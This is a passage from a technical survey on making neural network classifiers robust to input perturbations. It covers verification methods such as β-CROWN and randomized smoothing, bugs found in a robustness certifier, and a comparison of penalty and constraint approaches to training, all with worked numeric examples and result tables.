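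Both bounds are positive, so the prediction is safe.

The 0.6 is lower than necessary because it comes from the point (0.55, 0.05), which belongs to the other part, where x₁ is larger than x₂. Older fast bounds ignored such conditions. β-CROWN adds β(x₁ − x₂) to the score, where β is zero or more. In the inactive part x₁ − x₂ is negative, so the added term can only lower the score, and the minimum of the new expression is therefore still a valid bound. With β = 1 the expression is 2x₁, and the bound rises to the true value, 1.1.

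The α in the name is the slope of the line the verifier draws below a relu. This slope can be anything from 0 to 1. The verifier improves α and β by gradient ascent. Every allowed value gives a valid bound, so stopping early makes the bound looser but never wrong.

Earlier verifiers handled the split conditions with a linear-programming solver, which is slow and hard to run on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 questions per network and an hour per question.

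| Network | Solver-based: average time | Solver-based: unfinished | β-CROWN: average time | β-CROWN: unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 s | 36% | 118 s | 3% |
| Wide | 2,871 s | 49% | 78 s | 2% |
| Deep | 2,751 s | 39% | 6 s | 0% |

The solver's times come from earlier publications, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap.

Branching matters most for adversarially trained networks, which quick bounds can rarely certify. The next table gives results for three such networks on 200 test images. The last column gives accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on the accuracy any verifier could prove.

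| Network | Quick bound (CROWN) | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, network A | 1.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, network A | 35.5% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, network B | 21.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% |

Adversarial training followed by verification works on some networks but yields almost nothing on others. On the MNIST network, almost all the apparent weakness came from the quick bound, not the network. But 18.5% of network B's images are still undecided, and verification failed almost completely on the adversarially trained teacher in De Palma's experiments.

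### Training a network that is easier to verify

The number of cases depends on how many relus can switch, and training can reduce the number of relus that can. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) began with an adversarially trained MNIST network and ε = 0.1. Even with an hour for each image, its complete verifier could prove only 19 of 100 sampled images safe.

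They first made the weights sparser, which gives the verifier fewer variables. Penalizing the sum of the absolute weights raised the share of images proved robust to 82.17%, with a limit of two minutes per image. Setting tiny weights to zero raised it to 89.13%. Removing ReLUs that almost always stayed in one state raised it to 91.58% and cut the average solving time to 6.4 seconds, from almost 50 minutes at the start. Clean accuracy fell by 0.23 points.

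They then added a penalty for each relu that might switch. If l and u are the lowest and highest values the relu can receive, the penalty is

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u)$$

The product l·u is negative exactly when the range includes values on both sides of zero. In the small network at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.3, the first relu receives values from 0.9 to 2.1 and has a penalty of −0.99. The second receives values from −0.1 to 1.1 and has a penalty of −0.71. Training can lower the total by moving the second range away from zero. The program computes the ranges with interval arithmetic, which makes them too wide. It may therefore penalise some relus that cannot switch, but it never misses one that can.

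The table compares networks with and without this penalty. Both versions include the earlier measures, and attacked accuracy is accuracy under 40-step PGD.

| Data and limit | Penalty | Clean | Attacked | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | No | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| | Yes | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | No | 97.75% | 91.64% | 77.99% |
| | Yes | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% |
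| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | No | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% |
| | Yes | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| | Yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

On MNIST, the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, it nearly tripled the share of images proved robust but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. The network trained with the penalty may not be more robust, because its robust accuracy lies between 20.27% and 26.78%, which is within the range of 7.09% to 31.28% possible for the network trained without it. Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger proved share mainly to faster verification, which let the verifier finish more proofs within the two-minute limit.

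The penalty works with any training method and should help any complete verifier. Training on interval bounds soon gave higher certified accuracy, however.

### Certifying by a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common class. An ordinary network often misclassifies noisy images, so designers usually train the network on noisy images first.

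Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the leading class wins a share p of the votes in the long run, and p is more than half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

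The formula is exact when the boundary between the classes is flat. If the boundary lies at a distance d from the image, noise leaves the image on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ), so d = σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues showed that a flat boundary is the worst case, so for any other shape with the same p, only a perturbation of at least σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the vote.

In the small network, the score is positive when both x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are positive. With σ = 0.5, about 84% of noisy copies of (1, 0.5) meet these conditions, which gives a certified radius of 0.49. The network's own boundary is 0.5 away from that point. The certificate covers the vote over noisy copies but does not cover a single run of the network.

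The proof for smoothing uses only the share of votes, so it applies to any classifier, whatever its layers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the method's "black-box" property. This property makes smoothing useful for networks too large for branch and bound.

The main drawback is that a program can only estimate p from a sample. If 8,387 of 10,000 copies of (1, 0.5) vote for the correct class, the program can establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.83, and the radius shrinks to 0.47. The number of votes also limits the largest possible radius. If all 10,000 copies agree, the program can establish only that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6. Ten times as many votes would raise the limit to just 1.9.

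Hu and colleagues say smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. Existing versions typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. Their own competing method, LipNeXt, gives certificates without this statistical risk. Still, every certified network described so far misclassifies a much larger share of photographs than 0.1%.

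Adversarial training can enlarge the radius by making the votes more consistent. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the radius from 0.64 to 1.16. In a second study from 2019, Salman and other coauthors trained the base network on perturbations aimed at the vote and raised certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their attack averages the gradient over several noisy copies at every step, so training takes longer than ordinary adversarial training. Researchers have since improved results further by cleaning each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, before the network classifies it.

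### Retraining on counterexamples

When a complete verifier finds that an input is unsafe, it can return a counterexample for use in training. At (0.1, 0.2) in the small network with ε = 0.3, PGD could stop at a score of zero. A complete verifier would find a point with a negative score, such as (0.3, −0.1), which the designer could add to the training data. The designer then retrains the network, verifies it again, and repeats this until the verifier finds no more failures. Each round changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply and the verifier has to check every input again.

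Researchers who train networks to follow logical rules call this cycle continuous verification. It requires a way to turn a rule into a training loss, and a 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues provides one. The framework turns the rule's condition on the input into a box of allowed values, which need not surround any training example. It turns the condition on the output into a loss using a differentiable logic, which translates logical statements into formulas with usable gradients. For example, the logic DL2 turns the rule "the output must be at least 0.187" into max(0, 0.187 − output). PGD then searches the box for the worst violation, and training reduces it.

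They tested the framework on a small controller for a gliding drone that should follow a straight descending line. The controller receives six measurements and moves the drone's centre of mass. The table gives the share of cases in which PGD found no violation.

| Rule | Ordinary training | Training with DL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the line | 34.38% | 98.44% |
| Use a moderate setting near the line | 0% | 95.31% |
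| Pitch up when just above the line and diving fast | 0% | 95.31% |
| Never react too sharply to a small change | 0% | 71.88% |

The controller's typical error rose from 3% of the output's range to between 6% and 15%, depending on the rule. Flinkow and colleagues checked the rules only with random samples and PGD, so their figures don't prove that the rules always hold.

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, published in May 2026, added the missing step by using the same formula for training and for the verifier Marabou. It compared several logics, including a new one, QLL, which differ partly in how they combine conditions joined by "and". Gödel logic uses only the worst violation, so the others contribute nothing to the gradient. QLL uses a smooth approximation to the maximum. For example, if two conditions have violations of 0.2 and 0, one setting of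 QLL gives them 73% and 27% of the gradient.

The results below are for the rule that the correct class must keep the highest score when MNIST pixels change by up to 0.2. They are averages over five training runs, with a limit of 30 seconds per proof. STL is a logic originally designed for signals that change over time.

| Training | Clean accuracy | No violation found by attack | Proved | Undecided |
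|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Gödel logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

QLL led by a wide margin, but the share of cases proved had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. QLL also did best on a rule against confusing clothing with footwear, where Marabou proved 87.2% of cases for QLL and 31.0% for DL2. On a harder rule, that a network reading a die must never report two opposite faces at once, QLL's share was only 14.7%. These experiments compare logics, so they do not show how much each extra round of retraining would add.

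A project to build a small self-driving robot got stuck at the verification step. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network on 385 photographs of a toy road to locate the centre of the track. The rule was that a small change to the image should barely move the predicted point. Training with the rule greatly increased how often the network satisfied it in tests, but no tool could prove that it held:

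- α,β-CROWN needed modification because the network predicts coordinates, not classes.
- Reluplex and another verifier, BaB, did not support some of the network's operations.
- A fourth verifier, nnenum, stopped with an unexplained error, and a fifth, ERAN, gave no verdict.
- NNV, a toolbox for Matlab, did produce bounds, but they were too wide to be useful. On an image 112 pixels wide, with each value changing by 0.001, the predicted horizontal position could lie anywhere from 8 to 107. The network without the rule had almost the same range, 9 to 107.

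Bukhari and colleagues blame layers that many verifiers handle badly or not at all, such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. A designer who wants a proof should therefore choose the verifier before the layers. Bukhari and colleagues did not retrain the network after verification, but they cite a 2023 study by Habeeb and colleagues that collected unsafe paths of camera-guided vehicles to use in retraining.

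The cycle can also fail if training and verification use different versions of the rule. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, report such mismatches even for simple robustness rules. Suppose training ensures that no score changes by more than 0.05, while the verifier checks that the predicted class stays the same. If two classes have scores of 0.52 and 0.48, a change of 0.03 in each can reverse their order, so the network can satisfy the training rule and still fail verification. Cordeiro and colleagues recommend writing the rule once, in a language that software can translate for both training and verification.

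### Attacking with methods not used in training

When verification is too slow, a designer can still test the finished network by attacking it, but the attack should differ from the one used in training. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points its own attack reaches, so repeating that attack mostly measures how well training fitted those points. In an extreme case, networks trained with FGSM resisted FGSM but failed against stronger attacks.

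The small network shows how a different search can help. At (0.1, 0.2), repeating PGD from the original input gives a score of zero every time, but points with negative scores fill an eighth of the perturbation set. A search of 20 random points would have a 93% chance of finding at least one of them.

An attack that shares a weakness with training can give misleading results, as the Gödel logic results for MNIST show. The attack, a version of PGD, found no violation for 94.7% of inputs. Marabou found violations in nearly all of its test cases, proving none safe and leaving only 0.4% undecided. The attack followed the gradient of the loss used in training. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* points out that in DL2 and fuzzy logics such as Gödel's, this gradient vanishes once an input satisfies the rule. An attack that starts from such an input therefore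 has no gradient to follow, even if a violation is nearby.

A useful set of attacks therefore varies the loss, the starting points and the search method, much as AutoAttack does. Attacks can also reduce the computation needed for verification. Wang and colleagues ran 200-step PGD first and skipped verification for any image on which the attack succeeded.

### Limits of the checks

A certificate covers only the stated perturbation set, and it guarantees that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct. Verification before release usually covers only the neighbourhoods of test images, which Bukhari and colleagues note gives no real guarantee for images the network has not yet seen. Smoothing and Lipschitz certificates can narrow this gap because a program can compute them for each new image.

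Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. In earlier verification competitions, a counterexample could miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance and still count, so one tool could prove a rule while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter checks for 2026, under which a counterexample must satisfy the original conditions exactly before it can overturn another tool's proof. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one. But it loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some errors may go unnoticed.

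The certifying software can also contain mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in a published program by Leino and colleagues that computes Lipschitz certificates:

- The program could badly underestimate the Lipschitz constant of a layer with small weights.
- It certified any output in which all the scores were equal, although the slightest change can break such a tie.
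- Rounding could reduce the constant of a layer with very tiny weights to zero, which makes every prediction appear perfectly stable.

To exploit the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network with no robust training and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. But they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified. The network's robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%.

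The replacement program has a computer-checked proof that its code meets its specification. It uses exact fractions and estimates each layer's spectral norm with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, instead of power iteration, which approaches it from below. Stopping early therefore cannot make a certificate too large. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 2 and leaves the other unchanged, power iteration might give successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00, while Gram iteration gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.00.

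On an MNIST network at a Euclidean radius of 0.3, the new program certified 95.74% of predictions and the flawed one certified 95.76%, so the extra safety barely reduced the share certified. The new program handles only simple networks with fully connected layers and no added constants. On CIFAR-10, its calculations take hours, and the certified accuracy is 35.95% at a radius of 36/255. LipNeXt reaches 81.7% at that radius, but its certification code is not computer-checked.

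## Do constraints work better than penalties?

The answer depends on the kind of constraint. A limit built into a network's layers holds for every input, so it supports proofs that a penalty alone cannot. A constraint can also be a condition that training must satisfy, such as keeping the average loss on clean images below 0.8, but experiments have not shown that such conditions clearly beat a well-chosen penalty.

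### A problem with one number

Suppose training has to choose a number θ that minimises (θ − 3)², but θ may not exceed 1. The best permitted value is 1. A penalty method drops the limit and charges for exceeding it:

$$(\theta-3)^2+\lambda\max(0,\theta-1)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). A weight λ of 1 gives θ = 2, 9 gives 1.2 and 99 gives 1.02. No finite weight brings θ to 1, because the squared penalty is almost flat near the limit, while the original objective is still falling at a rate of 4.

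A multiplier method uses the term μ(θ − 1) instead and adjusts μ during training. Each round has two steps:

1. Find the θ that minimises (θ − 3)² + μ(θ − 1), which is 3 − μ/2.
2. Add the violation, θ − 1, to μ, but never let μ fall below zero.

| Round | Multiplier μ | θ | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The violation halves every round. The multiplier settles at 4, where it balances the objective's slope, and θ settles at 1. Anyone who already knew the multiplier's final value could have fixed μ at 4 from the start.

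A third method is to build the limit in by writing θ = 1 − u² and training u. Every value of u satisfies the limit, so training can stop at any time, whereas a multiplier method stopped after four rounds leaves θ at 1.25. Orthogonal layers work the same way. The method requires a formula that produces only permitted values, and no such formula is known for a condition like "the average loss must be below 0.8".

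### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight is the wrong default for any requirement that must be met. Their criticism applies to the weighted sum, which adds a constant times the restricted quantity to the loss, but not to penalties on the violation itself, such as the squared penalty above. The solutions those penalties give approach the correct one as the weight grows.

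For some problems, no weight in a weighted sum gives the right answer. One of their examples is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, which has the solution x = π/6. With weight c, the weighted sum is cos x + c sin x. This is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is always at one end. A weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin x much further below the limit than necessary.

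Plain multiplier updates do not converge on this problem either, for the same reason, so Ramirez and colleagues had to damp them. The damped version is equivalent to a classical method that combines a multiplier with a squared penalty.

Their practical argument is that penalty weights are harder to tune than multipliers. In one test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 reached the target. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.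 In another test, which required at least half of a network's weights to be zero, searching for the right penalty weight took seven runs, while a multiplier can meet the requirement in one. The multiplier made runs 5.2% longer in the first test and 1.6% longer in the second.

Ramirez and colleagues also point out that lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement while looking like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change. They accept that penalties suit preferences that are not strict requirements, that multipliers can oscillate, and that a condition met on the training data may fail on new data. Neither of their two tests involved perturbed inputs, so using multipliers in robust training needs separate evidence to support it.

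### Parseval networks

For limits built into layers, the natural penalty to compare is the one in Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*. They wanted each layer's weight matrix W to be close to orthogonal, so that it would not magnify changes in its input. Their penalty is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^{\top}W-I\|^2$$

which is zero when W is exactly orthogonal. After every ordinary weight update, the program takes one step that reduces the penalty:

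$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^{\top}W$$

This changes each stretch factor σ of the matrix to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. For example, the first layer of the small two-input network stretches every input by √2, or about 1.41. The table shows the layer's stretch factor after repeated steps.

| β | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

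With β = 0.1, the layer still magnifies changes after three steps. In real training it gets only one step before the next ordinary update moves the weights. Cisse and colleagues chose not to minimise the penalty fully each time because doing so is slow and might move the weights far from where the ordinary update had put them. They also considered exact methods based on the Cayley transform, but judged that these required too much computation for neural networks.

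Small errors compound in deep networks. If each of 50 layers has a stretch factor of 1.01, the whole network can magnify a change by up to 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6. A certificate that assumes a constant of 1 could then be about 1.6 times too large. The designer can still get a valid certificate by bounding each layer's actual stretch after training and multiplying the bounds, but training doesn't ensure that the product will be small.

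Brau and colleagues note that with β = ½ the penalty step is the same as the first-order Björck–Bowie step, which is part of a standard algorithm for projecting a matrix onto the set of orthogonal matrices. Repeated steps converge quickly if all the stretch factors start between 0 and 1, and rescaling the matrix can ensure that they do.

Stopping early is less of a problem here than the general warning suggests. When every σ is between 0 and 2, the size of 1.5σ − 0.5σ³ is at most 1, so a single step stops the layer from magnifying anything, even though the matrix is not yet orthogonal. This requires applying the step to the whole matrix, but for large layers Cisse and colleagues suggest updating only a random subset of rows, which leaves the others uncorrected. Brau and colleagues say that the penalty's proof of convergence no longer holds for convolutions.

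Parseval networks also contain a true constraint. Where an ordinary network adds several signals together, a Parseval network takes a weighted average, and training projects the averaging weights exactly so that they are never negative and always sum to 1. The final layer has only an ordinary penalty on large weights, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is not fixed.

Cisse and colleagues reported that their networks matched the best clean accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of house-number photographs, and were more accurate than ordinary networks on adversarial examples. Adding adversarial examples to the training data helped further. Networks with exact limits usually have much lower clean accuracy, but this does not show that the penalty is better, because much of the gap comes from training for margins large enough to certify. Prach and Lampert showed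 this by comparing two loss settings.

### A ceiling on the clean loss

The second kind of constraint restricts the average loss. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, looked for the most robust network among those that perform well on clean images:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\le\rho$$

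The ceiling ρ applies to the clean loss, which a program can measure directly. The worst-case loss is still an objective, and the program can only estimate it by attacking the network. A network can therefore meet the constraint whether or not it is robust.

Training starts with a multiplier ν of zero and repeats three steps:

1. Attack each image in the batch with a version of PGD that adds a little random noise at each step.
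2. Update the weights to lower the attacked loss plus ν times the clean loss.
3. Compare the average clean loss with ρ. Raise ν if the loss is above the ceiling and lower it, though not below zero, if the loss is under it.

In one run on CIFAR-10, the clean loss began above the ceiling and ν rose. After several passes through the data, the clean loss no longer exceeded the ceiling, ν began to fall, and training could concentrate on the attacked loss.

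For the attacked loss on CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues used the same kind of measure as TRADES, the disagreement between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. With ν fixed, the total is therefore essentially the TRADES loss on a different scale, with β = 1/ν. The multiplier distinguishes the two methods, and the researchers tested its effect by switching it off. The results below are all for ResNet-18 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

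| Training | Setting | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | β = 6 | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| Adjusted multiplier | ρ = 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| | ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| | ρ = 0.7 | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| | ρ = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed weight | ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| | ν = 0.5 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| | ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

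Robey and colleagues concluded that their method's robustness depends on adjusting the multiplier, but their results support this only weakly. The fixed weight of 0.1 gave higher accuracy than the ceiling of 0.5, both on clean images and under attack. Compared with the ceiling of 0.7, it was 1.1 points better on clean images and 0.8 points worse under attack. The highest accuracy under attack came from an adjusted multiplier, but 0.1 was the smallest fixed weight they tried, and accuracy under attack was still rising as the weight fell.

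The comparison with TRADES has a similar weakness. A β of 6 corresponds to a fixed weight of about 0.17, yet fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 gave clean accuracies of 86.4% and 86.8%, about six points above TRADES. The fixed-weight runs used no multiplier, so most of the new method's lead in clean accuracy must come from other differences in training.

The ceiling on cross-entropy also needed tuning, because few designers know in advance what value they need. Robey and colleagues tried 11 ceilings, and accuracy under attack was highest with a ceiling of 1.1 for ResNet-18 and 0.6 for the larger ResNet-50. Their method took about 422 seconds per pass through the data, the same as TRADES, compared with 288 for adversarial training and 28 for ordinary training.

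These results are now mainly of historical interest. The tests used only FGSM and 20-step PGD attacks, which can overstate robustness, and the leading CIFAR-10 networks have since reached much higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

### Does each condition hold on new data?

Robey and colleagues also made a theoretical case for the multiplier. For a penalised loss, standard learning theory guarantees only that the total will be similar on new data. Suppose the clean loss is 0.5 and the attacked loss is 0.8 on the training images. If the two swap values on new images, the total is still 1.3, but the clean loss is now 0.8, above a ceiling of 0.5.

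They proved a result about each part separately, for a loss that is convex in the network's outputs. It rests on three assumptions:

- For any two networks of the chosen design, another network of that design comes close to the average of their outputs.
- Some network meets the ceiling with room to spare.
- For every network of the design, both the clean loss and the worst-case loss on the training examples are close to their true averages, and the gaps shrink as the number of examples grows.

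Under these assumptions, the multiplier problem has, with high probability, a solution whose clean loss on new data is at most ρ plus a small error. The value of the multiplier problem is also close to the lowest worst-case loss possible under the ceiling. The possible error in that value grows with the multiplier, so the guarantee is weaker when the ceiling is hard to meet.

The result depends mostly on the third assumption, that both losses carry over to new data for every network of the given design. If so, they also carry over for a network trained with a fixed penalty, and the constraint adds only a stated level for the clean loss. Robust overfitting also makes the assumption doubtful for the worst-case loss.

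The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the good solution. Robey and colleagues have convergence results for models whose loss is convex in the weights, such as logistic regression. For neural networks, they rely on evidence that gradient descent usually finds good weights, and they suggest updating the multiplier more slowly than the weights.

### Hard conditions on individual examples

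Later work moved away from a single ceiling. Robey's thesis restates this method, then covers training for robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them, and training in which the attacker and defender have different objectives.

In *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, Zhao and Kronqvist (2024) start with a trained network and look for the smallest change to its weights that satisfies two constraints. The network must classify every adversarial example in a given set correctly, by at least a tiny margin, and its loss on the training data must not rise by more than a set amount, which may be zero.

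Ideally, the first requirement would cover every allowed perturbation of every training image that the network already classifies correctly. That would mean infinitely many conditions on more than 100,000 weights, which no solver can handle. Even with a finite set of perturbations, the problem is too hard to solve directly, so Zhao and Kronqvist approximate it with a series of simpler problems with linear conditions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small sets of adversarial examples were enough to make attacks succeed less often, with little change in clean accuracy.

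They also proved that some finite set of examples would be enough to make the network fully robust around those training images, because each corrected example protects a small region around it and finitely many regions can cover the perturbation set. The number needed is far too large to use in practice. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even if each region were half as wide as the perturbation set, covering the set would take 2⁷⁸⁴ regions, or about 10²³⁶. The conditions are strict, but they apply only to the listed examples, so the evidence of robustness elsewhere still comes from attacks.

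### Constraint losses

Researchers who train networks to follow logical rules often speak of a "constraint loss". Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, write it as

$$L^{*}=\alpha L+\beta L_C$$

where L is the ordinary loss and L_C measures how badly the network breaks the rule. With α and β fixed, this is a penalty. In their experiments α was 1 and β was 0.2, and PGD searched for inputs that broke the rule.

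They compared four meanings of robustness, each of which must hold for every input within a distance ε of a given image:

- **Correct class:** the correct class keeps the highest score.
- **High confidence:** the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.52.
- **Limited change:** the output moves by no more than a fixed amount δ.
- **Proportional change:** the output moves by no more than L times the distance the input moves.

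A small change in a network's output can alter the predicted class, as in the mismatch that Cordeiro and colleagues described. The class can also stay the same when the output changes a lot, such as when the network's probability for the digit seven rises from 51% to 91%.

Casadio and colleagues trained networks with 30 hidden units on small pictures of clothing and on German traffic signs, then used the verifier Marabou to check 200 test images from each collection. Each column represents a training method, and each cell gives the share of images for which the property held, first for clothing and then for signs.

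| Property checked | Ordinary | High confidence | Limited change | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 1.5% / 0.5% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 3.0% | 34.0% / 4.5% |
| Limited change | 0.5% / 0% | 1.0% / 0% | 65.8% / 24.0% | 100% / 97.0% |
| Proportional change | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Training for proportional change did not achieve that property on any image, which can happen with a penalty. It did give the best results on the weaker properties, and Casadio and colleagues recommend training for a stronger property than the one a designer needs to verify. However, their settings favoured this outcome. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the output could move by at most 1 under the proportional rule, but by up to 10 under the limited-change rule. The better results may therefore be due to the stricter limit rather than the form of the rule.

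They also compared constraint losses with other training methods, using networks with 100 hidden units. Adversarial training made these networks the most resistant to attacks on the limited-change and high-confidence properties, and the limited-change loss helped less. Adding randomly perturbed or FGSM images to the training data made them less robust than ordinary training did. In an 18-layer network, added data helped, but less than the other robust methods. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 88.2% to 85.1% on clothing and from 92.4% to 83.5% on signs. With the limited-change loss, clean accuracy was 88.2% on clothing and 93.3% on signs.

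### How the families compare

The table brings together results from this and earlier sections. Training costs are relative to ordinary training of a similar network.

| Family | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Training cost | Checking cost | Tuning | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | Up to about 94% on CIFAR-10 | About N times, for N attack steps | Attacks, or slow verification that often fails | Attack strength, stopping time | ImageNet |
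| Input-gradient penalty | None | 78% on ImageNet, against 84% for ordinary training | About 2.5 times | Attacks | Penalty weight, smooth activations | ImageNet |
| Ceiling on clean loss | Approximate, for clean loss only | 82% to 86% on CIFAR-10 at useful robustness | About 15 times | Attacks | Ceiling, multiplier step size | CIFAR-10 |
| Orthogonality penalty | None without measuring each layer | Close to ordinary training | Little extra for convolutions | One bound per layer | Penalty weight | CIFAR-100 |
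| Built-in Lipschitz limit | Certificate for any input | 82% to 93% on CIFAR-10, up to 57% on ImageNet | From 13% extra, depending on the layer | One run of the network | Margin and temperature | ImageNet, two billion weights |
| Certified training | Proof for each input that passes a check | About 80% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 55% at 8/255 | About twice for interval bounds, more with attacks | From two runs to many minutes per image | Heavy, with many interacting settings | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels |

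The results in these rows are not directly comparable, because the studies used different networks, data and perturbations. In particular, most built-in limits certify robustness to perturbations much smaller than the 8/255 usually allowed in attacks.

Several direct comparisons are missing. None of these studies trains an orthogonality penalty and exact orthogonal layers with the same architecture, loss and required margin. Brau and colleagues chose not to rank even the exact constructions by performance, because the best choice depends on the available memory, the computation and the target radius. None of the studies tunes a fixed weight as carefully as a ceiling on the clean loss and measures both under AutoAttack. Casadio and colleagues ran the verifier on networks trained with constraint losses but not on adversarially trained ones.

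The closest comparison between a built-in limit and a training bound is still SortNet against training on interval bounds. SortNet did better on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, but much worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet.

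## What is knowledge of the perturbation worth, and what if it is wrong?

All the methods so far depend on the designer's description of the perturbation. Training with a correct description can raise accuracy under that perturbation by 20 percentage points or more, but if the description is wrong, a network that looks robust may have almost no protection.

### Training with a model of the variation

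A size limit can lead a designer to train against the wrong perturbations. Suppose the only change that ever affects the small two-input network is dimming, which multiplies both coordinates, and therefore the score, by the same positive factor. The score then never changes sign. Dimming (1, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.2) changes x₁ by 0.6, so a size limit must be at least 0.6 to cover it. That limit also allows (1, −0.1), where the score is −0.2. A designer who knows about the dimming can leave the network alone, but one who knows only the size of the change would retrain it against perturbations that never occur.

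Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replaced the size limit with a model of natural variation. This is a function G(x, δ) that applies an alteration with setting δ to an image x. G can be a formula, as for rotation, or a generator that has learned from unlabelled images, as for snow. The training objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L\big(\theta,\,G(x,\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

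They proposed three algorithms, each with a chosen number k:

- **Model-based data augmentation (MDA)** draws k random settings and trains on all k altered images.
- **Model-based robust training (MRT)** draws k random settings and trains on the altered image with the highest loss.
- **Model-based adversarial training (MAT)** runs k steps of PGD on the setting instead of the pixels, then trains on the result.

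Random draws work better with a model of variation than with pixel perturbations, because the model usually has far fewer settings than an image has pixels.

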